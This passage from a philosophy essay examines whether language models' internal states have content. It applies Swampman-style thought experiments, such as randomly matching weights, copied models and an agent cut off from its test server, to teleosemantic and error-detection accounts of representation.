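Connected tools pose a problem for the strict requirement that a system's states have content only if it can detect its errors. Suppose two copies of a finished model get the same request for a median function and are both told that a test tool is available. The tool works for one copy, but the other copy's test server is unplugged. If the copies also make the same random token choices, they go through the same activations and write the same faulty function.

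The first copy can find out that the function is wrong, but the second can't, assuming it wouldn't notice the mistake by rereading. On the strict requirement, a state of the first copy could be about medians while the same state in the second copy is about nothing. If someone plugged the server back in while the second copy was writing, that copy's states would acquire content at that moment.

Most of the accounts considered so far allow identical internal states to differ in content, as when speakers on Earth and Twin Earth have grown up around different liquids. The two copies, however, have identical pasts, and the tool hasn't yet done anything for either of them. They differ only in what would happen if they ran the tests.

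One could reply that a system can have a capacity without exercising it. Bickhard requires only that errors be "at least potentially detectable". A swimmer on dry land can still swim, and the second copy could still use test results if it had them. Tsui's results support this distinction, because the models that left an error in their own replies could often correct the same error in a user's message. On this reading, a model's states don't lose their content when it is cut off from test results.

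The reply needs a limit, because a stuck fuel gauge could also become part of a system that detects its errors if a mechanic added a second gauge and a device to compare the two. The defender can answer that the gauge would need new parts, whereas the model can already respond to a failure message. That distinction is fair, but it makes the requirement much weaker. A model that had never been connected to any tool would satisfy it, as long as it would respond properly if someone connected one. The system would no longer need to receive feedback while it operates, only to have a disposition to use it, which the model acquired in training.

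The disposition must also be selective. Suppose a broken test fails a correct function for computing the median. If the model rewrites the function as readily as it would a faulty one, it is responding to test failures rather than to errors. A better response would be to work out the median by hand and conclude that the test is wrong.

### Which part has the content

A defender of the strict requirement could also say that the content belonged to a larger system that included the model, the test program and the files, rather than to the model alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that we may need a more modular theory for such systems, in which different components acquire content through different histories and roles.

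The coding agent fits this suggestion quite well. The test program's output is about a mismatch because a programmer designed it to report mismatches, so its content is derived, like that of the thermostat's metal strip. On a teleosemantic account, if the model's activations represent anything about medians, they do so because of how training shaped them. They would keep that content even if the server were unplugged, just as a person's visual system keeps its functions in a dark room.

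The strict requirement is harder to divide this way. If it applies to the whole system, unplugging the test server breaks up the system that had the content. But the model's activations were part of that system, and a defender of the requirement still has to explain what they represent once the model is on its own. The system's boundary is also unclear. Without a test server, a user can still read the code, see that it mishandles lists of even length and tell the model. If she counts as part of the system, the system can still detect the error, but by the same reasoning the driver and her fuel gauge form a system that can detect the gauge's errors.

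How long a repair lasts also depends on what we count as part of the system. Some agents keep a file of notes, which the model reads at the start of each conversation. Suppose the model writes in this file that median functions need a rule for lists of even length. The repair lasts until someone deletes the file if the system includes the notes, but only until the conversation ends if the system is just the model. A colleague whose agent uses the same model with an empty notes file may still get the faulty function.

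## A copy with the right structure and no history

A model's weights are a list of numbers that a computer can copy, so two agents can run the same model. Suppose instead that a network got the same weights by chance, without any training. It would behave exactly like the trained model, but it isn't obvious that its activations would be about anything. Donald Davidson raised a similar question about people in 1987.

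### Lightning in a swamp

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the sounds he makes.

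Suppose Swampman passes the gate on his first night and a cow triggers a state just like HORSE. On selection-based accounts, he hasn't made a mistake, and he wouldn't have been right if the animal had been a horse. On these accounts, a state has a function because of what earlier states or mechanisms achieved. Nothing in Swampman's brain descends from anything earlier, so his state has no function and therefore no content.

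In *On Swampkinds* (2014), Millikan notes that she described a similar double in 1984. Davidson was concerned with the double's missing personal history, whereas she was mainly concerned with its missing ancestors.

Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a difficulty about consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone is conscious of at a given moment depends only on their body's physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman experiences red when he looks at a tomato. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the body's present state, while Neander and Papineau deny that consciousness requires genuine intentional states.

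### Explaining the intuition away

Neander accepts that Swampman has no thoughts and tries to explain why people believe otherwise. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye results from a process such as selection, so we habitually infer functions from the appearance of design. This habit misleads us when the appearance is accidental. She and Millikan also compare content to water. Someone in 1700 could have imagined water that wasn't H₂O, although there couldn't be any. Likewise, we may be able to imagine a Swampman with beliefs even if there couldn't be one.

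The comparison shows only how the intuition could be wrong. To conclude that it is wrong, we need a reason to think that content depends on history the way being water depends on molecular composition, and Millikan gives two.

One reason concerns what psychologists can generalise about. Swampman is like Davidson because they have the same inner makeup, and Davidson is like other people because genes get copied. So we can infer from Davidson's salivation reflex that Swampman probably has one too, and we can infer that Davidson has one from the fact that humans generally do. But nothing directly connects Swampman with humans in general, so she concludes that human psychology doesn't cover him. This seems a better argument that Swampman isn't human than that he has no representations. An animal that evolved on another planet wouldn't be connected with humans either, yet its states could have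 content on a selection-based account.

Her other reason is stronger. Swampman has a state that responds to Davidson's wife, but it might also respond to her sister Elise in the garden. To say that he would be wrong about Elise, we have to count some of his possible reactions and ignore others. He would also react to a convincing mechanical rabbit as he does to a real one, and to apple-like fruit on a distant planet as he does to apples. The usual solution counts only reactions under normal conditions. But Millikan argues that what is normal for a person's use of a concept depends on how that person acquired it, and Swampman never acquired his. Anyone who thinks Swampman has thoughts as soon as he appears needs another way to choose the reactions that count. Fodor's asymmetric dependence was meant to provide one, but it has the difficulties described earlier.

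The online post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the disagreement as a choice between structural and historical optimisation, which usually occur together. That is reasonable if we only want to decide how to use the word "meaning", but someone who chooses structure still has to explain what makes Swampman wrong about Elise.

Papineau gives a different reply, also described in the encyclopedia. He accepts that Swampman might have thoughts, but says this doesn't matter because teleosemantics concerns what intentional states are in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. Schulte objects that even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts is incompatible with reducing content to selection history. If being a belief consists in having a certain kind of history, nothing without that history could be a belief.

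### Swampman's first day

According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but holds that they can acquire it as he learns from feedback. Suppose he reaches for a cup, misses, and adjusts his next reach. The states that guide his arm can have content once his successes help to explain why he keeps reaching in a certain way. Learning may not be necessary, because Shea thinks outcomes that keep an organism alive can also give its states content. Eating breakfast, for example, helps to explain why Swampman is still alive at lunchtime.

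On this view, Swampman would soon have some thoughts, as intuition suggests, but he would acquire content piece by piece. Millikan mentions the thought of molybdenum, a metal Swampman may never encounter or hear about. Practice with cups would not give that state content. He could start to use the name "Gödel" after reading it in a newspaper, but on Kripke's account he would have to intend to use it as the writer did, and this intention would itself need content.

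The copy's first miss would be a failure but not a misrepresentation, because the state that guided his arm had no content yet. The same is true of the first frog ancestor's strike at a leaf.

### Functions without a past

Bickhard objects to basing functions on history at all. Suppose a lion molecularly identical to one in a zoo suddenly came into existence. On selection-based accounts, the zoo lion's kidneys have the function of filtering blood and the new lion's kidneys don't, though both filter it equally well. He concludes that having a function, in this sense, makes no causal difference to what an animal does now. He adds that such accounts are circular, because selection could favour the earliest kidneys only if filtering blood was already useful, and usefulness is itself a standard of better and worse.

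The charge of circularity seems answerable. A defender can say it is an ordinary causal fact that filtering blood helped animals survive, and that filtering became a standard only because it explains why later kidneys exist. The other objection is right about the lions, but it may be wrong about what history is supposed to explain. A dent in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it, though a dent of the same shape made by a stone would hold rain just as well. But if we know the dent is a footprint, we can explain its shape and have a reason to look for another nearby. Similarly, content based on history can explain why an animal has a certain mechanism, even if it doesn't help us predict what the mechanism will do next.

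Other philosophers still explain content by functions but base those functions on the present rather than history. On Timothy Schroeder's account, a part gets its function from a system that regulates it, using feedback to bring it closer to a goal state. A state in a toad's brain then represents prey if some system in the toad is disposed to change the state when it doesn't match whether prey is present. This makes error correction almost a condition of content. On Bence Nanay's account, which doesn't require feedback, a state that guides reaching for a cup represents the cup's position if carrying information about that position would contribute to the organism's fitness. Bickhard's own account bases function on contributions to keeping a system going, as when a candle flame melts the wax it burns. All three accounts seem to allow Swampman's states to have content immediately.

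In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that theories like Schroeder's and Nanay's face a dilemma. These theories base content on what a system is disposed to do. Because those dispositions depend on the rest of the body and the surroundings, the theories must specify which body and surroundings count.

- *The actual ones.* If a woman hallucinates a horse in a pitch-dark room, her visual system can't correct the state, because there is no light. On Schroeder's account, the state would then have no content. On Nanay's, an animal in a breeding programme so sheltered that nothing it does affects its fitness would have no states that represent its surroundings and guide its actions. But the woman's state still seems to represent a horse, and the animal still acts.
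- *Standard ones.* A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the film isn't part of the standard conditions for dissolving sugar. Similarly, the woman's visual system could still be disposed to correct its states in standard conditions. But Hundertmark argues that these are conditions in which her eyes, brain and surroundings work together as designed, and that design depends on past selection. The theory then needs history after all, and Swampman's states lose their content again.

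The first option has the same problem as the unplugged test server, because a state's content depends on whether something outside happens to be connected. The second is more open to dispute, since the standard conditions for dissolving sugar don't depend on the sugar's history. If the standard conditions for vision are defined as those in which correction works, the theorist still has to exclude some conditions, as Millikan pointed out, because there are also conditions in which Swampman's visual system would reliably adjust its states to fit mechanical rabbits.

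Garson argues more broadly in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that the main theories of function that supposedly avoid history all refer to it, for instance through what is statistically typical or through a species' natural habitat.

Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to base functions on what parts of a certain type do. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe one such account, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. A failing kidney still has the function of filtering blood because kidneys regularly do that. But Swampman's kidney has this function only if it belongs to the right type, and biologists usually use descent to decide which species an organ belongs to.

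### Random weights that happen to be right

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two similar cases for language models. In the first, called Swamp LLM, engineers pre-train and tune one model normally. They then give a second model random starting weights, which by an extraordinary coincidence exactly match those of the trained model.

If each of Othello-GPT's roughly 25 million weights could have any of 65,536 equally likely values, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in

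$$65{,}536^{25{,}000{,}000},$$

a number with about 120 million digits. But the coincidence is at least clearly possible. Millikan reports that biologists object to Swampman because large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when someone throws their ingredients together. Cells have to build them through long series of reactions. Weights don't have to be built up in this way, since any values the computer can store could come up in a random draw.

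Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the lucky model's states have no content of their own, for two reasons. Because the model has no causal history, its states don't carry information about the world. And because no selection process shaped it, its states have no functions, so there is no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes and others as failures. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions, much as Swampman's first day does on Shea's account.

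The first reason applies to some states better than others. If Sydney were the capital of Australia, people would have written different pages, so the trained model would have had different weights. The lucky model would have had the same weights, so it carries no information about which city is the capital. But a lucky duplicate of Othello-GPT would still respond to the moves in its input, and its activations would match the board as reliably as the original's. Swampman's eyes also respond to whatever is in front of them. On an account that requires only a present lawful connection, both could therefore have some content immediately. For such states, whether they have content depends on the second reason.

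In the second case, called Lucky Pre-Training, the second model goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the weights of a fully tuned model. This model does have a history, so Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states have whatever content pre-training can provide, which is none if their argument from pre-training fails. If a state in the first model gets its content from tuning, the matching state in the second model lacks that content.

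After a few updates, a tuned network and its frozen copy had nearly the same weights but different histories. Here the weights match exactly, so any difference in content can come only from the histories.

### Copying the file

Developers normally get two models with the same weights by copying a file, so the copy has its weights because the original has them. The swamp cases lack this causal link. In the encyclopedia's description, no machine copied Swampman from Davidson.

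A copied file might inherit its original's history, as offspring inherit their parents'. According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, a thing's functions on Millikan's theory depend on its reproductive lineage, so a young frog's reflex has a function before the frog has caught anything. A copied model seems to have such a lineage, since developers copy a model because it works. The copy also inherits every change that training made to the original, whereas a frog's offspring don't inherit what the frog learned.

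Suppose a copying error changes a few weights, and the copy names the wrong capitals. If the copy inherited functions from the original, it is malfunctioning, like a diseased heart. A network that had the same weights by chance wouldn't be malfunctioning, because it never acquired a function.

A printed text inherits content too, but only derived content. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, a photocopier reproduces what a person wrote, whereas a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before. Copying the model therefore reproduces the mechanism that writes the sentences, and on their account the history of this mechanism is what matters. They also hold that a model built around an unchanged language model inherits whatever grounding the language model has. So if the original's states have underived content, the copy's should too, but if the original's states get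 all their content from people's interpretations, copying won't change that.

The best reason to let copies inherit content is that running the "original" also involves copying. A computer loads the weights from storage into memory whenever it starts the model. If copying removed the effects of history, the model's states would lose their content whenever a server restarted. Millikan makes a similar comparison about people, writing that "John tomorrow will be a sort of copy of John today".

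### A past with failures, or a present ability to notice them

The frog has a past in which failures had consequences, but it can't notice that a pellet isn't food. Swampman has no such past, but if a "horse" mooed, he would be surprised and look again, just as Davidson would.

Networks can differ in the same way. A copied model that has no tools and never spots its own mistakes has a history of error correction but lacks the ability to correct errors now. A duplicate of the coding agent's model that formed by chance would have no such history, yet it could correct its faulty median function if it were connected to the test program.

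The claim that content requires error-correcting feedback can therefore express either the intuition that content requires past failures or the intuition that it requires the ability to notice new ones. The two are easy to confuse because ordinary people have both the past failures and the ability. The table shows which of these each account requires.

| Account | A past in which failure had consequences | A present ability to notice error | Do any of Swampman's states have content at first? |
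|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | No | No | Yes |
| Kripke, for names | No, only a chain of uses | No | Not his names |
| Millikan, Neander | Yes | No | No |
| Papineau | Yes, in the actual world | No | Possibly |
| Shea | Yes, but the individual's own past is enough | No | No |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, and training is enough | No | No |
| Nanay | No | No | Yes |
| Schroeder | No | Yes, through regulation | Yes |
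| Bickhard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buckner | No | Yes, through learning | Probably |

Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that every teleosemantic project must meet a historical requirement and one about the present. But the second is only to analyze the present properties that make a system intentional, which is weaker than requiring error detection. An account of how a frog's eye produces SNAP and how its tongue uses it might be enough.

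Davidson comes closest to requiring both a past and the ability to notice error, since he reportedly also tied true error to recognising it. On a theory with both requirements, Swampman and the lucky networks would lack content, as would the frog and perhaps the visual states behind illusions. Such a theory would also have the difficulties of both approaches, since identical brains could differ in content because of their pasts, and a brain's states could lose their content because someone turned off the light.

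It is also hard to argue that content requires both a past and a present ability to notice errors. The main reason to require a past is that it determines which of a system's reactions are errors. If it does, the state already has a standard of correctness, whether or not the system can notice its errors. If the present ability could set that standard by itself, the past would be unnecessary. A defender of both requirements could say that the past determines what a state is about and the present ability makes that content the system's own. But then the frog's SNAP could be false even if the frog couldn't notice the error, and the ability would affect only whether the content was the frog's own.
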